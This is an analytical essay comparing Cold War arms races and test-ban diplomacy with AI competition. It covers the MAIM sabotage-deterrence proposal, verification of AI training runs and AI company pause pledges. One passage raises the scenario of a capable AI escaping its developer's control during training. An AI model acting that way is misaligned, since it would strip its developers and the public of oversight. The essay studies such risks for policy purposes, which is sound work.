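### Two races that began with a mistake

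The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was real. In two other cases, Americans raced against a programme that hardly existed.

The physicists who urged the American government to build the atomic bomb thought they were racing Hitler. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and in August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same materials and workers. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money after the German decision, and in its peak year it cost 0.4% of American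 GDP.

By late 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to go home because he no longer had a reason to be there. Officials made him hide why he was leaving from his colleagues, almost all of whom stayed. They tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Soviet spies inside the project helped Stalin get his own bomb by 1949, so work meant to beat Germany, which had already dropped out of the race, sped up the Soviet program.

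The second mistake was the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. He and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

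In 1961, by Ellsberg's account, new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four of these missiles. The United States had about 40. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. By then, the Soviets were building in earnest too.

*Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which Haydn Belfield co-wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, uses the term "suboptimal arming" for buildups that do not fit a state's real security needs. It recommends that officials be suspicious of new claims of a race. States can also underestimate a rival, as the unexpectedly early Soviet atomic test showed. But in both mistaken races, the Americans could not be sure that their rival was holding back, and they treated that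 doubt as evidence that it was racing. Secrecy prolonged the error because few people were allowed to see the evidence against it. Whether China is racing to build superintelligence is a similar question, and the evidence is mixed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Ordinary nuclear deterrence would not stop a state from building a dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a kind of deterrence that would, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to become the only one with superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage discourages states from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, when the paper was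 published.

The idea depends on how the project looks to a rival. If the state building superintelligence keeps control of it, the rival may lose its nuclear deterrent, the danger that Katzke and Futerman also stressed. If the state loses control, the AI threatens the rival anyway. The rival therefore has reason to fear both success and failure. Promises to use the AI peacefully would not help much. They do nothing about loss of control, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that it is hard to make a promise binding on a state that may soon be too powerful for anyone to punish. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

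The threats escalate from spying and covert interference with the training of models, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, to build data centres far from cities, and to develop ways of inspecting each other's work.

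They claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. Their TIME essay for a wider audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime". The evidence for the stronger claim is that AI projects are easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, that security at most labs is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a project can be vulnerable without anyone being deterred. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why states were not already threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have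 sounded absurd in 1930.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has estimated how likely this kind of deterrence is to work. He assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American work by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, and they may leave out cases in which the threat of sabotage is enough without an actual attack. But they show that deterrence can be unlikely to work even if each step it depends on is more likely than not.

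### What a rival can see

A state cannot respond to a project it has not noticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies will naturally watch chips and data centres, but that new algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to see. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It surprised senior American officials because it needed much less computing power than they expected. A state might miss a breakthrough like that. It might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Spying adds to the tension because agents who measure a rival's progress can also steal its work.

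Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would improve the information. This is a fair reply, but a state committed to sabotage has more ways to act on a false alarm. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when the threat should apply. To avoid this problem, they might have to threaten something other than the AI project, which looks much more like blackmail.

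It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but there may be no single moment at which AI research becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Hendrycks proposes a red line at full recursive self-improvement, in which thousands of AI models do research without people. Companies are approaching that line gradually as their models write more of their code, and it would be hard to say at what percentage another state should object.

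Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through early acts of sabotage. Vague threats do deter some acts, but they work better when a state knows it is committing the act, as it would when attacking a power grid. A government might not know it had crossed a line in AI research until the sabotage began.

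Whether sabotage can work also depends on how fast AI improves. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They think it would take months or years, which would leave time to intervene. MIRI would rather not depend on either estimate and proposes earlier limits, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. These activities are easier to see, but states would have to forgo many useful applications of AI to comply.

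### Delay and escalation

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the two series of AI war games that MIRI describes, players often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down.

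Some researchers at RAND, including Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have a more basic objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is about what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Weak sabotage can therefore deter only if the rival also threatens a worse punishment. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and successful sabotage means a loss of 10 in wasted investment. The state does better by continuing unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. If its rival can add enough punishment to raise the loss to 100, that threshold falls to 50%.

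Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking others. If it refused all inspections and kept hardening its facilities, other states would know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. This goal is more modest than preventing superintelligence, and sabotage that only delays a project might achieve it, provided the delay does not lead to war.

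The most serious worry is that sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threats of sabotage would not be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr and his colleagues worry that the threats would be credible enough to keep everyone on edge. They foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs of a breakthrough. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

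Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame the wrong party. They see a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and a state that sabotages its project as defending itself. But the state whose data centres were attacked would probably disagree, and whether war follows depends on how it reacts. Under MAD, both sides have cities to lose, whereas states have different amounts to lose from attacks on data centres. Russia has a weak AI industry and might gladly trade such attacks with the United States, so the threat of retaliation in kind would hardly deter it.

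### Would superintelligence end nuclear deterrence?

MAIM is most urgent if superintelligence would let one country disarm another, which Fearon doubts. To escape retaliation, a country would need either to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence. The first would require finding submarines, trucks and hidden stores and hitting them all together, in an operation with thousands of steps that no one could rehearse. The enemy could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Some information is also unavailable to any AI, however intelligent. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, for example, no AI can predict it.

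Fearon therefore sees less reason to race or to attack. A second-place country with nuclear weapons would still be very hard to conquer or coerce, which weakens the race argument's premise about the gains from leading. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the advantage comes less from any one weapon than from inventing new ones faster than others can respond. Fearon accepts that countries may need to strengthen their forces and that this could start another dangerous arms race. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not address the fear of losing control of them. A government that did not believe his argument might still attack.

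Other researchers at RAND have proposed ways to reduce that fear. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China keep up with each other, prepare their societies for accidents and misuse, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would seem like the last chance to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, to avoid disaster however fast the technology develops.

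These plans ask for nearly the opposite of MAIM. Under MAD, states protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like cities, which should stay exposed so that no one dares to make a bid for dominance. Mazarr treats them more like missile silos, which a state should protect so that no one is tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better case if superintelligence is likely to arrive suddenly, because a protected project would then frighten rivals. If it is likely to arrive gradually, Mazarr has the better case, because exposed data centres would mostly invite attacks. Leaving AI projects open to foreign spies and saboteurs is also risky because criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses.

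### AI and nuclear weapons compared

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, a known attacker and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because MAIM works by stopping a project early and does not need retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. That is a closer comparison than MAD, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack.

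MAIM is harder to achieve than nuclear deterrence because the AI race looks winnable and a nuclear war did not. Leaders already dreaded nuclear war, so they only had to be persuaded not to start one. Under MAIM, they would have to give up something they want. Wildeford and Delaney note that some Americans would object to losing the chance to make the world more democratic. Their Chinese counterparts would presumably object to giving up their own hopes too.

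Nuclear deterrence and MAIM also need different things to be visible. Satellites eventually let the superpowers count each other's missile silos, which ended errors like the missile gap. The superpowers could not track every submarine, and this helped deterrence because hidden submarines guaranteed retaliation. In the AI race, outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and under MAIM anything hidden is a reason for suspicion.

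Timing also differs. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, but nuclear arsenals took years to build, so each side could usually adjust to what the other was doing. With AI, a rival might have plenty of time to respond to each new model but not know which ones mattered. If research then sped up sharply, the rival might have very little time left to respond.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and a president could order the programme to change course, but private companies build most frontier AI. China would address a threat against an American project to Washington, while a company with its own investors and rivals would run the project. Delaney expects the government to take a larger role if attacks begin. Before then, it could comply with a threat only if it knew what its companies were doing and had the power to stop them. An attack on a data centre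 could also cut off hospitals and businesses that use the same machines, which would make it look like an attack on the whole country.

The largest difference is that a sufficiently capable AI might escape its developer's control during training or testing, before anyone had decided to use it against an enemy. Nuclear weapons can have accidents, but a bomb in storage does not improve itself or escape, and the superpowers could build tens of thousands of them and avoid catastrophe as long as no one launched them. With AI, a state that waited to respond until its rival used such a system could be too late. Any restraint on AI therefore has to cover development. MAD did not limit the development of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers could do so only by negotiating.

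## Two Cold War attempts at restraint: nuclear tests and biological weapons

The superpowers' first serious attempt to limit the development of nuclear weapons was to stop testing them. Engineers could not fully trust a new bomb design until they had tested it, so a halt to tests would slow the invention of new weapons without affecting existing ones. Halting the training of new AI models would work similarly.

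Testing also frightened the public. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo produced a 15-megaton explosion, nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

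### The Soviet halt of 1958

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests and asked the United States and Britain to stop too. It gave up very little by doing so, because it had just finished a large series of tests, the Americans were about to begin one, and it reserved the right to resume if the others carried on. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type".

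Britain and the United States did carry on testing. Britain exploded its most powerful hydrogen bomb that April, and a chronology published by the human rights organisation ICAAD lists 35 American tests in the Marshall Islands between April and August. But the Soviet announcement put Eisenhower under pressure. He had worried since 1954 that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and his letter offered talks between technical experts on how to verify a ban. Khrushchev agreed. The experts met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The next day, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty negotiations began on 31 October, provided the Soviets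 did not test either.

All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline. Andrei Sakharov had proposed that the Soviet Union wait at least a year and replace some tests with computer calculations, according to a passage from his memoirs in teaching material from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). Khrushchev refused. Soviet tests resumed on 30 September and continued into the first days of November, after the Americans and British had stopped. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the continued Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviets had carried out their last test on 3 November, four days before his statement. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the joint moratorium would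 have ended in its first week.

Eisenhower could overlook a few extra Soviet tests. A panel led by Hans Bethe had reported that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958. That lead gave the Americans the margin that Jervis considered so important.

The Soviet halt was self-serving, and neither rival copied it at first, but it helped to start a bargain by making it more embarrassing to refuse talks. It was probably not the only cause, because some of Eisenhower's science advisers were already arguing for a ban. The experts' conference gave both governments something to agree on before they had to trust each other.

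### Thirty-four months without a treaty

The three powers did not test again until September 1961, although Eisenhower let the formal moratorium lapse at the end of 1959. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to test, promised to give notice first, and said that weapons research would continue. After that, the moratorium was largely informal. It did not bind France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960. It was also unclear what counted as a test. Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments in which nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT.

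Negotiators came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May and the Paris summit collapsed. American military leaders kept pressing for new tests. They suspected the Soviets of testing secretly, and in April 1961 the director of the CIA could not rule it out because he thought detecting a small explosion would be a "matter of luck".

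By the summer of 1961, the two sides were in a crisis over West Berlin and both leaders were preparing to test. In July, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he had decided to resume testing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Sakharov openly objected. Later that month, Khrushchev met Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy. A Soviet transcript, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), records him saying that his scientists wanted tests for a 100-megaton bomb and that the Americans might begin testing "and thereby help us". Kennedy also hoped to avoid the blame. In early August, he told his advisers that the United States should resume fairly soon but had a problem with opinion at the United Nations.

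The Soviets tested a bomb on 1 September, which solved Kennedy's problem. He ordered underground tests, which began two weeks later, and afterwards asked, "What choice did we have?" Truman had said much the same about the hydrogen bomb. On 30 October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as the three powers had conducted in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

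The collapse has several explanations. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a reason to look strong, and his military wanted new weapons. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States had tested over a hundred times and the Soviet Union only 70. A halt preserved the American lead, so the Soviets had more to gain from resuming tests. Roussel and colleagues' model of the AI race produces a similar situation, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it does not.

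The halt covered tests but not preparations for them. An American intelligence official said that Soviet designers had worked vigorously since 1958 and that preparations at the test sites had probably begun in the spring of 1961. The discussion, recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, included the point that a treaty would not have prevented such preparations either. A pause in training AI models could have the same weakness. If research continued, companies would build up untested ideas and could make up much of the lost time when the pause ended.

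A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. It has never come into force, but Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that all five have had declared moratoria since then. By the 1990s they had a great deal of test data and good computer models, so they had less to learn from another explosion. Monitoring had also improved. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, says in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026) that its network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. A moratorium can evidently last without a treaty in force when countries gain little from the banned activity and can detect it when others do it. In 1961, countries still had a lot to learn from tests and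 could easily hide small ones.

### Three inspections or seven

A treaty that banned all tests had to deal with underground ones, which released little or no fallout but shook the ground much as an earthquake does. Seismometers could detect many of these shocks without identifying the cause. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious places. The two sides argued about how many visits to allow each year:

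| Date | American and British request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The final American figure comes from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to accept five inspections. The two sides also misunderstood each other. Khrushchev believed that an American diplomat had offered two to four inspections, but Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the diplomat had mentioned only eight to ten.

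The request for 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified shocks above a certain size, which implies about 100 such shocks a year. Suppose the Soviets hid five tests among 100 shocks, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit to the right site always produced proof. Twenty inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one test, seven would have about a 30% chance, and three about a 14% chance. The number of inspections needed also depended on how many earthquakes could not be told apart from tests. If the five tests were hidden among only 30 unidentified shocks, seven inspections would have about a three-quarters chance of catching at least one.

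After underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts wrongly concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviets challenged the figures, but the Air Force work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error. Meanwhile, the RAND physicist Albert Latter showed that an explosion in a huge underground cavity might produce a much weaker shock. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some officials doubted that anyone could dig it. Opponents of a ban, led by the physicist Edward Teller, treated such possibilities as a reason to have no agreement.

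Khrushchev resisted inspections partly because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Giving them free access might have ended the American fear of a missile gap sooner, and Khrushchev wanted that fear to last. He also called the inspectors spies, which was partly fair, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would get "qualified observers" into a closed society.

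Historians and participants disagree about how close the two sides came to banning all tests. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, later regarded the failure as a tragic missed opportunity. Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the negotiators had settled on a number of inspections. They seem to have the better case, because the sides had not agreed on how inspections would work, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the treaty, and Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

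### A ban on what outsiders could detect

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Like the Soviet halt of 1958, this was a promise that one side made first and could withdraw. Khrushchev admired the speech, and on 2 July he proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, an idea he had rejected when the Americans offered it earlier. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in less than two weeks. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August.

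The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Explosions in the open spread radioactive debris and send sound waves through the air, so each country could watch for them from outside the other's territory. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost at once. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests.

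There were reasons besides verification to exempt underground tests. The public was most afraid of fallout, which the treaty greatly reduced. The weapons laboratories could also keep working underground, which helped win over the Joint Chiefs, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. The treaty was a success for public health but did little to slow the arms race, as both superpowers made underground tests routine. Kennedy had also hoped to discourage other countries from building the bomb, but France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

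### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. Unlike the Soviet halt of 1958, this decision did not depend on what other countries did. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

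The United States could stop alone because it did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used them against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological weapons were also unattractive to generals because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the attacker's own side. They were potentially cheap, and a country with a huge nuclear arsenal had little reason to advertise a weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. For the United States, stopping looked better than continuing whether or not the Soviets stopped, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. The military considered chemical weapons more useful, and Nixon's order, reproduced in the Meselson Archive's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, kept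 them for deterrence and retaliation.

Some accounts of Nixon's decision stress lobbying by scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, and others stress his wish to look peaceful during the Vietnam War. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) finds a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. Humanitarian feeling may have mattered, but Nixon would have found it harder to overrule the military if it had valued the weapons more.

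The renunciation helped produce a treaty. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, and it took effect in 1975 (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work with the same organisms for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

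### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but outside scientists disagreed about the cause for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

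The United States committed a violation too, when the CIA kept a secret stock of toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* cites this breach alongside the Soviet one, though a forgotten stockpile is a much smaller violation than the Soviet weapons industry.

Historians disagree about why the Soviets cheated. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence may have encouraged them when it used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. Other accounts give more weight to Soviet biologists, who saw a way to get money for their field and persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new kinds of weapons. Both explanations could be true. Many Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections no one could show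 them otherwise.

The cheating harmed the United States less than a supporter of the race argument might expect. The Soviets had a large secret lead in biological weapons for nearly two decades and gained no obvious advantage from it. They could not have used the weapons against the United States without risking nuclear war. An American programme of the same size would not have cured anyone or prevented the accident in Sverdlovsk.

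But the unilateral halt left most of the danger in place. A contagious disease that escaped from a Soviet laboratory could still have reached Americans. A country that stops alone avoids causing accidents itself but is still exposed to everyone else's, as an AI company that stopped alone would be.

### Applying the record to AI

*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, starts from the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. It imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain amount of compute. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing without capping its progress. Daley draws three lessons from scholars of arms control: inspections that show whether a country is complying also expose its secrets, better monitoring technology can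 also improve spying, and the decision about how much checking is enough is political, because no instrument removes all doubt.

Daley worries most that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

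The first lesson applies well to AI, and may apply with more force. Khrushchev worried about what inspectors would see on the way to an earthquake zone. An inspector in a data centre would be among a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps military ones. In 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem by banning only tests they could detect from afar, but it is hard to find an equivalent for AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether a large data centre is training a new model or serving customers, much as seismometers detected underground shocks but could not identify them. A forum post, *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), argues that a pause is meaningless if cheating is undetectable. Daley is more hopeful about large training runs, which need a lot of chips and electricity, but he expects compute to become a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve.

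A ban limited to large, visible training runs might also repeat the main weakness of the 1963 treaty, which let the superpowers move their tests underground. Companies could similarly put more effort into algorithms and smaller runs. The treaty still removed much of the immediate harm because the tests that were easiest to detect, those in the open, were also the ones that spread fallout, whereas the most visible AI work is not necessarily the most dangerous.

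The test-ban record gives less support to the second lesson. Better seismology showed that there were fewer suspicious earthquakes, which helped the Americans reduce their demand from 20 inspections to seven. The improvement came from distant instruments that revealed little about Soviet industry. Daley worries that AI could extract secrets from harmless-looking records, such as logs of when a company's chips are busy. This prediction is plausible, but the test-ban talks did not demonstrate it.

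His third lesson fits the history best. Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs reached opposite conclusions about the same imperfect monitoring. McNamara thought the United States would be in more danger without a ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing and had little reason to accept any doubt. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) likewise advises people who design checks on AI to avoid worst-case thinking.

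That advice is easier to follow when one violation cannot decide the contest. Eisenhower was satisfied with a "reasonable level of deterrence" against cheating, because a few small secret tests would not have disarmed the United States. Even the huge Soviet biological programme did not upset the nuclear balance. If a single hidden training run could give its owner a permanent lead, a government would have better reason to dwell on the worst case. An AI violation could also take effect sooner. A secret nuclear test gave a country data, but it still had to build the weapon, whereas a completed training run yields a model that its owner can copy and use at once. Daley accepts both points. He expects a leader confident of a lasting advantage to refuse monitoring, and he wants checks that work during training.

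The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the whole comparison, calling it a category error to treat AI, a general-purpose technology, as a weapon that treaties can count and cap. This objection is stronger against copying missile treaties than against copying a test ban, which limited an activity rather than the number of weapons. It applies most clearly to the Biological Weapons Convention, which tried to separate forbidden from permitted uses of ordinary laboratory equipment. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Advanced chips are similarly versatile, but fewer places make them, and they use far more electricity when thousands run together.

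In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic that, with enough preparation, checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones. The preparation may take a long time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty, and Daley thinks AI developers and governments will have to work much faster. The Geneva experts of 1958 wrote a report good enough to start a moratorium in only seven weeks, but the governments then spent years arguing about what it had left out.

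## Company promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Governments ordered the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and could end it at will. AI developers have mostly had to decide for themselves whether to stop, because no law required them to stop at a particular point. Some promised in writing to hold back in certain circumstances, then revised those promises as they considered more carefully what their rivals might do.

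### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every key developer, and to be imposed by governments if the labs did not agree quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request applied only to the few developers able to train such a system and did not cover other AI research or products already on sale.

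By the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI had written earlier that developers might "at some point" need to agree to limit the growth of compute, and the signers replied that the point was "now."

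None of the leading labs announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done part of what the signers wanted. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. Outsiders could not see what any of these companies was training, so a lab that stopped for six months would have struggled to prove it and could not have told whether the others had stopped too.

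### A pause tied to safeguards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the letter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, regardless of what others did.

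Suppose tests show a model is close to being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The policy calls for filters that block such requests and security that makes the model hard to steal. If these aren't ready in time, the company stops work until they are, however fast its rivals are moving. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the pledge meant that if the tools outran the company's ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

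The promise was useful even if no pause ever happened, because a company that wanted to avoid stopping had to finish its safeguards on time. This gave the safety staff a deadline that everyone else in the company cared about. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, along with the model Claude Opus 4, without having to stop work.

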